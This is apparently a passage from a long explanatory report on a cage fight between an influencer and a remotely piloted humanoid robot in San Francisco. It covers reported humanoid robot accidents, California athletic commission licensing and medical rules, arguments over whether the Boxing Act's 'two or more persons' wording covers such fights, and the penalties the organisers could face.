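Humanoids have hurt a few people outside the cage, mostly by accident. SFist's *SF Fighting Robot Company to Open Gym, Storefront on Van Ness* (2026) mentions a robot in China that slapped a child, and a Unitree robot that reportedly kicked its handler in the groin while copying his movements. In the second case, the software may have worked as intended, and the handler may have been standing too close to the robot when he kicked. Another robot frightened an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment.

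REK has had a near miss of its own. Futurism reports that when DeREK brought down its crane, Liv and the company's chief technology officer, Amanda Watson, had to back away, and part of the robot's head flew up as it hit the ground. The article mentions no injuries. The pilot wasn't choosing those movements, so a pilot's good intentions would not have protected LaPenna from a similar fault.

The most serious allegation concerns a different company, the humanoid maker Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, is suing it for dismissing him after he raised safety concerns. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel says he warned executives that the company's robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance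 and calls his allegations false. The gash, if he is right about it, shows what damage a household robot can do by mistake, but not how hard a T800 kicks.

These cases are too few and too loosely reported to give an injury rate. Nobody counts how many hours humanoids spend near people, and a robot that slaps a child is far more likely to make the news than one that hits nobody.

### Who could have stopped the fight

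None of the detailed accounts of 18 September mentions an emergency stop or a doctor at the cage, which a licensed fight would have. REK may have had both, and it would be surprising if nobody could switch the robots off. REK uses referees at its robot-only fights, where SFist describes them carting damaged machines away on a stretcher, but no report identifies a referee with the power to stop LaPenna's bouts.

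A useful emergency stop for this kind of fight would need two stages. The first would block new punches and kicks while the balance controller kept the robot standing, so that someone could pull the person clear. The second would cut the power once a fall could no longer hurt anyone. Someone other than the pilot should hold the button, because the pilot is busy trying to win and may not see that an opponent is hurt. Wyoming's draft rules cover shutoff, but California had no such rule for REK to follow.

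The Los Angeles Times describes only one stop, when LaPenna asked to end the third bout and REK honoured the request. A fighter knocked unconscious by a kick couldn't make that request.

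## What California requires before a fight may be held

In a licensed California fight, a doctor would have examined LaPenna beforehand, and a referee or a doctor at the cage could have stopped the bout without his having to ask. These safeguards developed from a law that was originally a ban.

California's first legislature made prizefighting a felony in 1850, according to the California Supreme Court's *Hudson v. Craft* (1949), a case about an 18-year-old hurt in an unlicensed boxing match at a carnival. In 1899 lawmakers allowed sparring in licensed clubs, with a doctor present and limits on the rounds and gloves. Voters tightened the law in 1914, allowing only amateur bouts of up to four three-minute rounds, with no prize. On 4 November 1924 they passed an initiative that created the commission and allowed professional boxing under its supervision.

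The court thought one of the law's chief aims was to protect fighters, mainly from promoters but also from their own "ill-advised participation". LaPenna's participation fits that description fairly well, since he pushed for his fight and at first wanted no padding.

### Who decides

The commission has seven members. The governor appoints five, and the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Peter Villegas chairs it, and an executive officer, Andy Foster, runs its daily work. Section 18611 of the Business and Professions Code lets the members make rules, which appear in Title 4 of the California Code of Regulations. Under section 18602.1, protecting the public is their highest priority and outweighs any interest that conflicts with it.

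Foster told commission members in 2023 that events brought in at least 85% of the commission's revenue. By March 2026 its fund had fallen to about $185,000, from $1.9 million before the pandemic, and the commission had requested a $300,000 loan, according to its minutes (California State Athletic Commission, 2026). The commission therefore has a financial reason to let promoters try new kinds of fight, although a small event that needs many staff could cost it more than the event brings in.

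The California State Athletic Commission's *Laws & Regulations* (2018) remains a useful guide to the steps, and the section numbers given here match the current list in the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Business and Professions Code*. Some of the law has since changed, including through SB 1456, which became law in September 2024, according to the California Target Book's *SB 1456* (2024). Since January 2025, section 18645 has provided for six doctors, up from five, to advise on medical and safety standards. The commission filled all six places in December 2024, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

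A more recent bill, AB 2130, would not have changed the licensing steps REK faced even if it had passed. It would have let the commission put sponsors' logos on the clothing of referees and ringside doctors to raise money for fighters' pensions, according to the Assembly Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism's *AB 2130* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 2130* (2026) records that a committee held the bill on 14 May. GovBuddy's *AB 2130* (2026) still listed it with the Assembly Appropriations Committee in late August, just before the session ended.

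### From the promoter's licence to the first bell

REK, as the promoter, would first need a licence under section 18641. To stage professional fights, it would also have to post a bond under section 18680 as a financial guarantee that it would meet its obligations.

Each event then needs the commission's prior approval under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 18640*, which also requires a licence to promote or take part in a boxing or martial arts contest. A promoter has to allow time for approval because the commission sends its own inspectors to events. In March 2024 it had 67 inspectors and 171 officials, according to the California State Athletic Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). It still couldn't staff the date that Team Combat League, which runs boxing matches between teams, wanted later that month.

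Fighters also need licences under section 18642. Section 18642.5 requires them to show first that they are able to perform, which helps keep beginners away from opponents who could badly hurt them. Under section 18712, professionals must also provide negative tests for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C, taken within 30 days before applying. Section 18649 bans licensed fighters, including amateurs, from using alcohol or any substance on the World Anti-Doping Agency's prohibited list.

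Next comes the medical examination. Section 18706 sets the timetable:

- A doctor examines each fighter no later than the weigh-in, which can take place at most 30 hours before the event begins.
- The doctor examines the fighter again, briefly, on the day of the event, at least an hour before the fighters enter the ring.
- The commission must receive a report within 24 hours after the match ends, with specific comments on the fighter's heart, nerves and brain.

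At the first examination, the doctor reviews the fighter's medical records and a questionnaire on matters such as recent weight changes, broken bones, eyesight problems, heart and lung conditions, and pregnancy. A fighter who reports any of these can't compete until a doctor has done an examination and decided that the condition doesn't put the fighter at risk.

A commission-approved doctor must attend the event under section 18705 and can stop a match under section 18707. The commission usually wants an ambulance there as well. In March 2026 it let the United States Fight League go without one at small events, but only in places with a 20-minute ambulance response time. That league bans blows to the head, requires headgear, and had needed an ambulance only once in ten years, for a broken arm. A fight in which a robot's metal foot may hit a man in the face would be a poor candidate for a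 similar waiver.

The commission chooses the referee under rule 370. The referee controls the match under section 18730, and section 18733 lists the grounds on which the match must end. Sections 18728 and 18723 set the weight and glove requirements for boxing, and rules 510 and 514 set them for martial arts, including MMA. Rule 502 applies most other boxing rules to martial arts, including rule 290 on medical insurance, so an MMA promoter must arrange that insurance too.

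Liv called LaPenna an amateur, and no report says whether REK paid him, but the Boxing Act covers amateur fights too. Under section 18646, the commission can let a nonprofit body run amateur contests if the body's safety and fairness standards are at least as high as the commission's. The California Amateur Mixed Martial Arts Organization does this for MMA. Amateurs must still have a medical examination, a doctor in attendance and medical insurance.

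### How the September fight compares

If the Boxing Act does cover fights with robots, which Liv disputes, REK missed at least the first two steps in the table, and probably the third. For most of the other steps, the reports don't show whether REK complied.

| Step | REK and LaPenna on 18 September | Could a robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter's licence and bond | No sign of either; the commission's letter treats REK as unlicensed | Applies to REK |
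| Approval of the event | REK did not apply | Applies to REK |
| Fighter's licence, ability to perform | No sign of a licence | It could show some skill, but the licence is for people |
| Blood tests | Unknown | No |
| Medical examination | Unknown | No, though an engineer could inspect it |
| Doctor at the cage | Unknown | Only the human needs one |
| Referee | Unknown | Its pilot could obey one |
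| Weight | LaPenna weighed 205 pounds | Yes, but the result means little |
| Gloves | LaPenna's had spikes | Yes, if REK padded its fists |
| Medical insurance | Unknown; LaPenna signed a waiver | Only the human needs it |

The waiver is no substitute for insurance, which would have helped pay for LaPenna's treatment if he had been badly hurt. REK wanted the waiver so that it wouldn't have to pay. The spiked gloves would probably not be allowed in a licensed fight. They were harmless to a machine without skin, but a well-padded pair might have prevented LaPenna's one reported injury.

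A robot cannot take a blood test, and the test would serve little purpose in this fight. It protects fighters from an opponent's infected blood, and only LaPenna could bleed. Nick, the pilot, could give a blood sample and pass a medical examination, but neither would make LaPenna safer, because Nick never entered the cage.

The ability test is less clear-cut. A robot can show that it can kick and get up after a fall, but a good result would partly reflect the pilot's skill, and a software update could make it out of date. LaPenna's ability is the more urgent question. When a bare-knuckle promoter applied to the commission in 2023, its representative stressed that its fighters were experienced and not "people off the street", a claim REK could not have made about LaPenna.

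A robot could also meet a weight limit. LaPenna was exactly at the 205-pound limit for a light heavyweight in MMA, a class that starts above 185 pounds. The Terminator was in the same class by REK's figure, but could have been as much as two classes lighter by EngineAI's. Weight classes work because human bodies are built alike, so a heavier fighter can usually hit harder and withstand more blows. A robot's motors and the hardness of its metal matter at least as much as its weight, so a commission would do better to limit the force of its blows.

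### How an unfamiliar fight gets approved

Rule 533 of the California Code of Regulations lets the commission authorise different rules for "full contact martial arts championships and exhibitions" as long as they don't endanger the fighters or the public. The commission could use it to replace the weight classes or glove rules for a fight with a robot. But rule 533 only overrides the commission's other rules, not the requirements that the legislature wrote into the Boxing Act, so a human fighter would still need a medical examination and a doctor at the cage.

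The commission has been willing to consider even slap fighting, in which opponents take turns striking each other in the face with an open hand and the one being slapped may not defend himself. Nevada sanctioned the sport in October 2022 to prevent unregulated matches, according to the Associated Press. Power Slap, a promoter co-owned by Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), then applied in California. The commission considered the request in San Francisco on 9 December 2023.

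The California State Athletic Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record a warning from its lawyer, Kenneth Swenson, that declining to regulate slap fighting might look like giving up authority over it. Unlicensed promoters could then hold events, and the commission would find it harder to enforce a cease-and-desist letter against them. Approving a single event would be enough to avoid this, even if the event went badly. This concern, which had little to do with safety, may help explain why the commission wrote to REK so quickly.

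Hunter Campbell, one of Power Slap's owners, told the members that 38.2% of its matches ended in a knockout, against 43% to 57% in the UFC, and that 6% of participants went to hospital. The knockout comparison is weaker than it sounds because an ordinary slap match lasts three rounds, with one slap each per round, so those knockouts took no more than six blows, while a UFC fight can involve hundreds. Campbell also said that 42% of participants received no medical suspension, the period for which doctors bar a fighter from competing, so 58% did receive one. He added that no brain scan had come back positive, but concussions often don't show up on ordinary scans.

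Diego Allende, a doctor on the advisory committee, saw no greater medical risk than in sports the commission already regulated, though he agreed there was little data. AnnMaria De Mars, a member of the commission, thought the injuries looked more serious than those in bare-knuckle fighting and asked about knockouts and hearing loss. Rose Gracie, from a well-known jiu-jitsu family, urged the members to refuse. She said nobody had hard data showing the sport was safe, and that repeated head injuries cause chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease.

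De Mars first proposed one trial event, with no more until the medical committee had reviewed the injury data. Another member, Scott Wetch, objected that the commission had just given a bare-knuckle promoter easier terms. The members then voted 6–0 for a compromise. Power Slap would get a temporary licence for one event, under rules it would negotiate with Foster. It would pay the commission's costs of writing the rules and collecting the data, and give its injury data to Foster and the medical committee. After reporting to the members, Foster could approve three more events himself.

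Days before the vote, Combat Sports Law's *Does the California Athletic Commission Have Jurisdiction To Approve Slap Fighting?* (2023) raised a legal objection too. It pointed out that Nevada regulates any competition in which blows may cause injury, while California's commission covers only boxing, kickboxing and martial arts. It argued that a sport that forbids self-defence is not a martial art, so rule 533 doesn't cover it. This is a good argument against slap fighting but a weaker one against REK, because LaPenna punched, kicked and took down his opponents, which looks much more like MMA than slap fighting does.

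Bloody Elbow (2023) expected California's vote to approve the sport to encourage other states to do the same. Power Slap has since held events in Louisiana and Texas, but none of its 28 numbered events up to 3 December 2026 took place in California, so the commission has never had the injury data it asked for from a California event.

The Bare Knuckle Fighting Championship got further, winning approval at the same 2023 meeting and holding an event at the Peacock Theater in Los Angeles on 27 April 2024 (California State Athletic Commission, 2024). A year later the commission's members voted 5–1 to give it a temporary licence for six events or one year, whichever came first (California State Athletic Commission, *Meeting Minutes*, 2025). By then they had noticed fewer failed drug tests, although some still doubted the sport's safety.

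REK would have a harder case to make than the slap-fighting or bare-knuckle promoter. Slap fighting had medical records from Nevada, and other states had held bare-knuckle events since 2018. Fights between people and robots have no comparable record, and REK's unexplained kick-force figure would not make up for that. The commission would probably want tests of how hard each robot can hit and a reliable way to stop it, and it would probably want to start with only one event.

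A lack of precedent does not always prevent approval, however. In March 2026 the commission approved three events under a new version of MMA without kicks, takedowns or ground fighting, after Foster said that no other state used that exact set of rules. But the format removed dangers from MMA instead of adding them, and its promoter had already held 40 events with the commission.

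## Whether a fight with a robot counts as a fight under the law

All these requirements depend on whether the Boxing Act covers a fight between a person and a robot, and nobody has settled that. No court is known to have ruled on it, and no lawyer appears to have published an opinion on REK's event. The closest commentary is a Combat Sports Law post on slap fighting, whose author conceded that until a court decides, "nobody knows for sure".

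### The wording of the Act

Section 18640 gives the commission authority over boxing, kickboxing and full-contact martial arts contests, as well as "matches or exhibitions conducted, held, or given within this state". The current wording, in Counsel Stack's *California § 18640* (2026), took effect in 2005 and sets no minimum number of people.

Under section 18625, a "contest" or "match" must at minimum be a fight "between two or more persons" with full contact that may physically harm "the opponent". The legislature last amended this section in 2013, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 18625* (2026). EngineAI was taking orders for the T800 about 12 years later.

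Section 18627's definition of martial arts lists karate, kung fu, tae kwon do, kickboxing and combinations of full-contact styles, including MMA. It ends with full-contact self-defence "where a weapon is not used", a condition that matters if the robot is a weapon.

The commission's phrase "involving any human" does not appear in the Act as printed in the California State Athletic Commission's *Laws & Regulations* (2018). The word "human" occurs in the full name of HIV and in a passage on medical research, but never in a description of what the commission regulates. The 2024 amendments did not change any of the three sections, as the list at the head of the California Legislature's *SB-1456 State Athletic Commission Act* (2024) shows. IBTimes Australia is therefore wrong to say that California has written a rule for any boxing or MMA contest involving a human, because the phrase comes from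 a letter the commission wrote. The commission's orders cite section 18640 but not section 18625, which contains the words Liv relies on.

### REK's argument

Liv has only ever put his case in a sentence or two. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. REK needed a licence only if it was holding a contest, match or exhibition.
2. All of those are fights between at least two persons.
3. A robot is not a person.
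4. LaPenna was the only person fighting, so REK needed no licence.

The claim that a robot is not a person is the safest part of the argument. American courts have been unwilling to apply words written for people to machines. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), for example, a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor because the Patent Act requires an "individual", meaning a human being. The Boxing Act uses "person" more widely in sections 18824 and 18830 to include corporations and other organisations, but those definitions are for ticket fees and closed-circuit broadcasts, and they don't mention machines. Even if a robot were a person, a T800 built in 2025 would be too young to fight professionally, because section 18702 sets a minimum age of 18.

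Other California laws also help REK. Section 597b of the Penal Code makes it a crime to cause an animal to fight another animal "or with any human being", which shows that the legislature explicitly covered fights between a human and something else when it wanted to.

Penal Code section 412, the older criminal ban on prizefighting, contains the same limit as the Boxing Act. It covers a fight, prizefight or boxing exhibition "between two or more persons", with or without gloves, for any price or reward (FindLaw, 2026). It also covers anyone who helps, including referees, trainers and surgeons, and still has the limits on amateur bouts that voters approved in 1914. A prosecutor who used section 412 instead of the Boxing Act would face Liv's argument again, and would also have to prove that somebody fought for a price or reward.

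REK has conceded most of the rest of the definition. Its video description denies any "predetermined outcome", the Los Angeles Times reports, so REK would find it hard to argue later that the event was theatre, like professional wrestling. That defence might have helped, because the legislature repealed the Act's separate article on wrestling exhibitions in 1989, according to the California Department of Consumer Affairs. REK also advertises its events as "brutal, full-contact combat", Tom's Hardware reports. Liv's remark that REK didn't want to hurt LaPenna makes little difference, because section 18625 covers contact that "may result" in harm as well as contact meant to cause it.

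To rebut the argument, the state must therefore either identify a second person in the fight or show that the law doesn't require one for an exhibition.

### Was the pilot the second person?

The obvious candidate for the second fighter is Nick. TecnoAndroid's *California blocca i match robot contro umano* says that in practice two people fought, one of them remotely, through a machine that copied his movements. The commission has not made this argument in public.

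There would be a good argument that Nick was a competitor, because he chose every attack, even though software worked out the robot's joint movements. REK also promotes its pilots as competitors. The video description gives LaPenna and Nick equal billing, and the company's slogan begins "Real pilots, real punches". This publicity would make it awkward for REK to argue in court that Nick was only operating the equipment.

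The law also has rules for people who act through objects. Under California's standard jury instruction on battery, the crime of using unlawful force on someone, a person can touch another indirectly by causing an object to touch them. If Nick had made the Terminator kick a passer-by, few lawyers would doubt that he had used force on that person.

There seems to be no California decision about a remotely operated fighting machine, but two other cases come close:

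- In *People v. Nealis* (1991), the appellate department of a California superior court held that a dog which attacks people on command can be a deadly weapon. A dog controls its own legs and jaws, much as a balance controller moves the robot's joints, yet the person who gave the command had committed the assault.
- In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board considered a $10,000 fine for reckless flying. Raphael Pirker had flown a small drone by remote control at the University of Virginia. He argued that it wasn't an aircraft. The board disagreed, and it treated Pirker, who was standing on the ground, as the operator.

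Section 3003 of the Fish and Game Code bans shooting an animal in California with a gun operated over the internet, so a hunter at a computer in another city still counts as the one who shoots. This supports the state on the general principle that remote control does not change who is acting. It also supports REK a little, because the legislature passed a specific law for remote hunting but not for remote boxing.

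These examples show that a pilot can be responsible for what a machine does. Section 18625 requires something narrower, a fight *between* two persons. Someone who sets a dog on a neighbour has assaulted the neighbour, but most people wouldn't say the two of them had a fight.

The rest of the Act is also written for contests in which both fighters are in the ring. Section 18765, for instance, bars any kickboxing or martial arts contest unless "each contestant" wears approved protective gear. If Nick was a contestant, he had to wear that gear, including a mouthguard, even though he controlled the robot from outside the cage. A court could avoid this result by applying such rules only where they make sense, but the more rules it has to set aside, the less likely it is that the legislature meant to include pilots.

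Wyoming's draft rules also treat the robot, rather than its pilot, as the combatant. According to Cowboy State Daily, they would license robot operators on terms like those for trainers and referees, which places the pilot among the fight's supporting staff. Bryan Pedersen, who chairs the Wyoming Combat Sports Commission, wrote the draft. It has no authority in California, but it is the only attempt by an American regulator to classify these roles.

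### Two replies: the safe pilot and the robot as a weapon

REK could also reply that Nick was never in danger, since LaPenna could punch the Terminator without hurting the man controlling it. This reply is rather weak on the statute's wording. Section 18625 is about full contact that may harm an opponent, and it doesn't require that both fighters be at risk. LaPenna was Nick's opponent, and a kick from the robot could harm LaPenna. Nick's safety does show, though, how far the event was from the fights the legislature had in mind.

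REK could also use the state's best cases to argue that the robot was a weapon and that the fight was therefore not a martial art, since section 18627 leaves out fights with weapons. If the robot is only a tool Nick used to hit LaPenna, it looks very much like a weapon. In *People v. Aguilar* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a "deadly weapon" in the state's assault law must be an object outside the body, so bare hands and feet don't qualify. A T800 is outside Nick's body, and under *Nealis* even a dog can be a weapon.

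In section 18627, "where a weapon is not used" comes at the end of a long list, straight after "self-defense conducted on a full contact basis", so it may apply to the whole list or only to self-defence. California courts usually attach such a phrase to the words just before it, unless the context or a comma suggests otherwise. In *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), the California Supreme Court treated a comma before the phrase as evidence that it applies to everything earlier in the list. Section 18627 has no comma there, which suggests that the weapon condition applies only to self-defence. If so, a fight can still count as MMA when someone uses a weapon, and REK's reply fails.

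The opposite reading also makes some sense. The legislature presumably wanted to leave out sports such as kendo, in which armoured opponents strike each other with bamboo swords, and kendo is no more "self-defence" than karate is. But winning this point would help REK less than it might hope, because Penal Code section 412 has no exception for weapons. A promoter who told a court that his employee attacked a guest with a weapon would also create a separate legal problem for himself.

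### Does "exhibition" reach further?

The commission's letter also covers exhibitions. The commission could argue that the two-person minimum doesn't apply to them because section 18625 defines only "contest" and "match". Courts generally assume that each word in a statute adds something, and the legislature had no reason to list exhibitions separately in section 18640 if they are just contests. The commission hasn't published this argument.

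Section 18625 makes it difficult to argue that an exhibition can have fewer than two persons. Under its definition, which Public.Law gives in full, "contest" and "match" include boxing, kickboxing and martial arts exhibitions, and mean a fight between two or more persons. If exhibitions are a kind of contest, then every exhibition must also have at least two persons. The Act's use of overlapping terms is not good evidence that each has a separate meaning, because the same definition lists a fight, a prizefight, a boxing contest and a pugilistic contest, and describes "contest" and "match" as synonyms.

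Other sections suggest what the Act means by an exhibition. Section 18860 lets the commission withhold the pay of a fighter who isn't trying to win, and section 18865 lets it discipline licensees for sham fights. Neither applies to exhibitions. Exhibitions therefore seem to differ from other fights in how seriously people compete, rather than in how many take part. The only exhibition the Act defines, a "wrestling exhibition" in section 18824, is a performance by "two or more individuals". REK's claim that both sides tried their best also makes its event look less like an exhibition in this sense.

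The state could instead rely on the opening of section 18640, which gives the commission control over "all professional and amateur boxing" as well as over contests. Section 18760 extends the word "boxing" to kickboxing and martial arts. LaPenna was plainly boxing, regardless of what his opponent was. This is probably the best textual support for "involving any human", and it doesn't depend on Nick. But this reading would also cover a boxer who hits a punchbag in front of an audience, and there is no sign that the commission has ever asked anyone to get a license for that.

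The California State Athletic Commission has stretched its definitions before. In its undated policy *Pankration Events in California*, its managers decided that pankration, a modern version of an ancient Greek sport that mixes striking and wrestling, was "full contact" under section 18627, even though the section doesn't name the sport. The commission went further when it approved slap fighting, as described in Bloody Elbow's *An insider's deep dive on how UFC got California to sanction Power* (2023). In both sports, however, two people face each other. The Act's phrase "any combination of full contact martial arts" leaves the commission some room to regulate new kinds of fight, but "two or more persons" leaves it much less room to count a robot as an opponent.

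### What the Act is for

The state's most appealing argument rests on safety more than on definitions. Voters created the commission because they were concerned about athletes' injuries and deaths, according to the California Legislature's *Background Paper for the California State Athletic Commission* (2024), and a kick in the face is no safer when it comes from a robot. On REK's reading, a beginner has a right to a doctor, a referee and insurance when fighting another beginner, but not when fighting a metal machine. The commission came close to this argument in its press statement about safety, and section 18602.1 puts public protection first.

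That section, though, governs how the commission uses its powers and doesn't define their scope. Many dangerous forms of entertainment fall outside it. Rodeos don't need the commission's approval, and section 18656 exempts even ordinary boxing matches between university students, which also carry a risk of concussion. The legislature chose which risks the commission regulates, so how dangerous an event is can't settle whether the commission has authority over it.

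A court would consider the commission's interpretation of its own Act but wouldn't have to accept it. In *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, including how carefully the agency reached it and whether it has been consistent. The commission sent its letter five days after a viral video, with no published explanation of the "two persons" problem, so a court would probably give the letter little weight.

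Any new guidance from the commission wouldn't solve this either, because even a rule that called a robot a contestant couldn't override the Act. The legislature could fix the problem by adding a few words to section 18625. Nevada may not need to change its law, since the passage that Combat Sports Law quotes doesn't mention persons.

### Fair notice

A promoter who breaks the Act may be committing a crime, and courts are wary of reading criminal laws broadly. The leading California example is *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970). A man attacked his pregnant former wife and killed the foetus, and prosecutors charged him with murder, which the Penal Code then defined as the unlawful killing of a "human being". The California Supreme Court held that the lawmakers who wrote those words meant someone born alive, and that broadening the meaning after the attack would deny him fair warning. The legislature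 added "or a fetus" to the definition the same year.

*Keeler* is fairly similar to REK's situation. A judge could think LaPenna obviously deserved protection and still conclude that nobody reading "two or more persons" would have known it covered robots. If a court wouldn't widen "human being" in a case as terrible as *Keeler*, it is hard to see why it would widen "persons" for a cage fight with a consenting influencer.

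The principle has limits. In *People v. Avery* (2002), the same court explained that a defendant gets the benefit of the doubt only when two readings are about equally convincing. Section 4 of the Penal Code also requires courts to read that code by the "fair import" of its terms rather than as narrowly as possible. This rule applies to section 412 but not to the Boxing Act, which is in a different code.

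The fair-notice problem is smaller for the pilot argument than for the commission's own argument. A court could accept the pilot argument without changing the meaning of "person", because Nick is one. It would only have to decide that a person can fight through a machine. REK could answer that no promoter would have guessed this in September 2026, though REK itself all but calls its pilots real fighters. For any later event, REK would also have the commission's letter, which can't create a crime but would make it harder for REK to claim it was surprised.

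The state also faces a difficulty with its criminal sections that none of the coverage mentions. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 18760* (2026), Article 15 of the Act "shall not apply to kickboxing and martial arts". Article 15 contains the Act's crimes, including both sections that the commission cited when it warned REK of a misdemeanor. The fight had kicks and takedowns, so it was much closer to MMA than to boxing. Taken literally, the exemption makes it harder for the commission to rely on those sections if it argues that the fight was MMA.

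The legislature probably didn't mean to exempt unlicensed MMA promoters from criminal penalties. The summary of existing law in the 2024 amending act describes a violation of the Boxing Act as a misdemeanor, with no exception for martial arts. But the legislature's lawyers wrote that summary, and it isn't part of the law. The exclusion wouldn't affect the need for a licence under section 18640, but it does give REK a second argument against a prosecution, separate from Liv's.

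### Four kinds of fight

The rival readings agree about some fights and disagree about others. The table applies them to four.

| Fight | REK: two people must be in the cage | A pilot can be the second person | Commission: one person in the cage is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person against a piloted robot | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Person against an autonomous robot | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
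| Two piloted robots | Not covered | Not covered, because no opponent can be hurt | Not covered |
| Two people | Covered | Covered | Covered |

LaPenna's fights are in the top row. If the robot also counts as a weapon, and the weapon phrase applies to MMA, the middle column changes to "not covered" in that row too.

If Nick can fight through a machine, the two pilots in REK's ordinary shows can fight each other through theirs, and those shows begin to look like contests between two persons. They still fall outside the law because it requires possible physical harm to the opponent, and both pilots are outside the cage. Read literally, the letter's phrase "involving any human" could cover even a robot-only show, since the pilots are human, but the commission evidently didn't mean that.

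The main weakness of the pilot argument is that it wouldn't cover an autonomous robot. IBTimes Australia suggests that removing the pilot would change the danger but perhaps not the legal position. That is right on the commission's reading, but under the pilot argument the legal position would change too. Without Nick, the state would have to name a programmer, or whoever pressed the start button, as LaPenna's opponent, and neither would be choosing any of the blows. A promoter could then escape the Act by replacing the pilot with software, which can't decide to go easy on a man who is hurt.

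A court that cares most about protecting fighters would dislike that result and might prefer the commission's broader reading, but it would have to explain why section 18625 includes the words "two or more persons." REK has the better argument on the text, particularly in a criminal case. If the state goes to court, arguing that LaPenna fought Nick would be safer than relying on a phrase that isn't in the Act.

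## What the organisers risk: penalties and claims for injury

The commission can't use its letter to fine REK, close a venue or jail anyone. If the fights are legal, REK can carry on. To stop the fights, the commission has to persuade a prosecutor or a judge.

### From a letter to a court case

The commission can act fastest against people who hold its licences. It is exempt from the state's Administrative Procedure Act, so it can suspend or fine a boxer at once and hold the hearing later. REK has no licence to suspend. Section 18843 of the Boxing Act, in the California State Athletic Commission's 2018 edition, allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It doesn't clearly limit them to licensees, but only a licensee can ask for a hearing, and the section on unpaid fines also mentions only licensees. The most common reason for a fine was failing to make weight, according to the California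 Legislature's 2019 review of the commission. For unlicensed events, the commission worked with the Department of Consumer Affairs' Division of Investigation or the local police.

A criminal case against REK would therefore probably start with a referral. The San Francisco district attorney would normally decide whether to bring charges, though the state attorney general could also do so. Prosecutors usually have one year to charge a misdemeanor, which gives them until 18 September 2027. The commission can subpoena witnesses and documents under section 18846, and could use that power to find out whether REK paid LaPenna or had a doctor at the cage.

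The commission could also ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding further fights. Section 125.5 of the Business and Professions Code lets it do this, with the approval of the department's director, against anyone who has broken the Boxing Act or is about to. The court could make REK compensate anyone hurt by the violation and pay for the investigation. If REK held a fight despite the injunction, it would be in contempt of court, which carries up to five days in jail and a $1,000 fine for each breach.

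A public prosecutor or the San Francisco city attorney could also sue under California's unfair competition law, which treats an illegal business practice as a civil wrong. The law allows injunctions and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

All these cases would depend on the Act covering a fight with a robot. A city ban would not have to, because section 18869 leaves cities and counties free to pass their own bans on fights. San Francisco could therefore pass an ordinance that explicitly mentions robots.

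The commission's finances may affect how it enforces the order as much as the law does. In 2021–22 it needed an extra $340,000 to pay the attorney general's office for unexpected litigation, according to the California Legislature's 2024 review. By March 2026 it had about $185,000 in its fund, so a case costing half as much would use up nearly all of it. A prosecution would cost the commission much less, because the district attorney would pay for it.

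REK could ask a court to declare that the Boxing Act doesn't cover its fights, without waiting for the state to act. Liv could then have the argument he says he wants without risking arrest by holding another fight.

### The offences and their penalties

The two sections cited in the letter don't set a penalty, so the general rule for misdemeanors in Penal Code section 19 applies. Penal Code section 412, the older ban on prizefighting, sets its own penalty.

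| Offence | What it covers | Maximum fine | Maximum jail term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18870 | Holding, attempting or helping to hold an unlicensed contest, match or exhibition | $1,000 | Six months |
| Section 18878 | Any other violation of the Boxing Act | $1,000 | Six months |
| Penal Code section 412 | Fighting for a reward, or helping with such a fight | $1,000 | 364 days |

Court surcharges can raise a California fine to roughly four times the stated amount. Under the first two sections, a judge can impose a fine, jail or both. Section 412 calls for a fine of at least $100 and at least 30 days in jail, although a judge may be able to grant probation instead. The section still lists a maximum jail term of one year, but a later law cut it to 364 days.

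*Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 18870* applies only to a "person or promoter to whom this chapter applies". The commission's letter, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, similarly warns only people who are "required to be" licensed. A prosecutor would therefore have to win the argument over "two or more persons" before REK's missing licence mattered. Section 18878 doesn't avoid the problem, because REK can't violate an Act that doesn't apply to it. The California Legislature's 2019 review doesn't help the commission, since it describes a martial arts contest as unarmed combat between "two or more individuals".

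Section 412 has the same two-person requirement but covers far more people. If LaPenna fought for a reward and Nick counts as the second person, the text on FindLaw covers both of them, the venue's owner and anyone who bought a ticket or placed a bet. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a hundred spectators, but a venue's lawyer might still advise against hosting the next fight.

The section makes an exception for amateur boxing, but REK would struggle to use it. A man of LaPenna's weight must wear gloves of at least eight ounces, with soft padding spread evenly over the knuckles, and LaPenna's gloves had spikes. Police officers must also stop an amateur bout if the fighters are too unevenly matched or one is in danger of serious injury.

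Section 18870 covers anyone who "directly or indirectly" holds an unlicensed fight, so Liv can go to jail even though a company can't. Nick could be charged with helping.

A charge of assault is also possible in theory, though prosecutors seem unlikely to bring one over a sore hand. In *People v. Samuels* (1967), a California appeal court held that consent is generally no defence to a beating, but made an exception for ordinary blows in sports such as boxing. It would be awkward for REK to argue under the Boxing Act that LaPenna's fight wasn't boxing and then rely on that exception to defend Nick, but a court could accept both arguments because the exception isn't limited to licensed sports.

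### What has happened to other unlicensed fights

The usual unlicensed fight in California is a "smoker", a full-contact event that a gym may pass off as sparring. Beginners enter smokers because there is no official level below amateur, and often no medical staff are present. According to the California Legislature's 2024 review, the commission still relied largely on complaints to find these events because it had few staff and little money. The commission's staff also scanned fight websites and blogs. REK put its fight on YouTube, so it was much easier to find than a gym that wants to avoid attention.

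The commission sends cease-and-desist letters to deter such events. The two legislative reviews mention no letter that led to charges in their accounts of enforcement, and no such California case has turned up in the coverage of REK. Some letters may have led to minor cases that never made the news, and most organisers may stop when they receive one.

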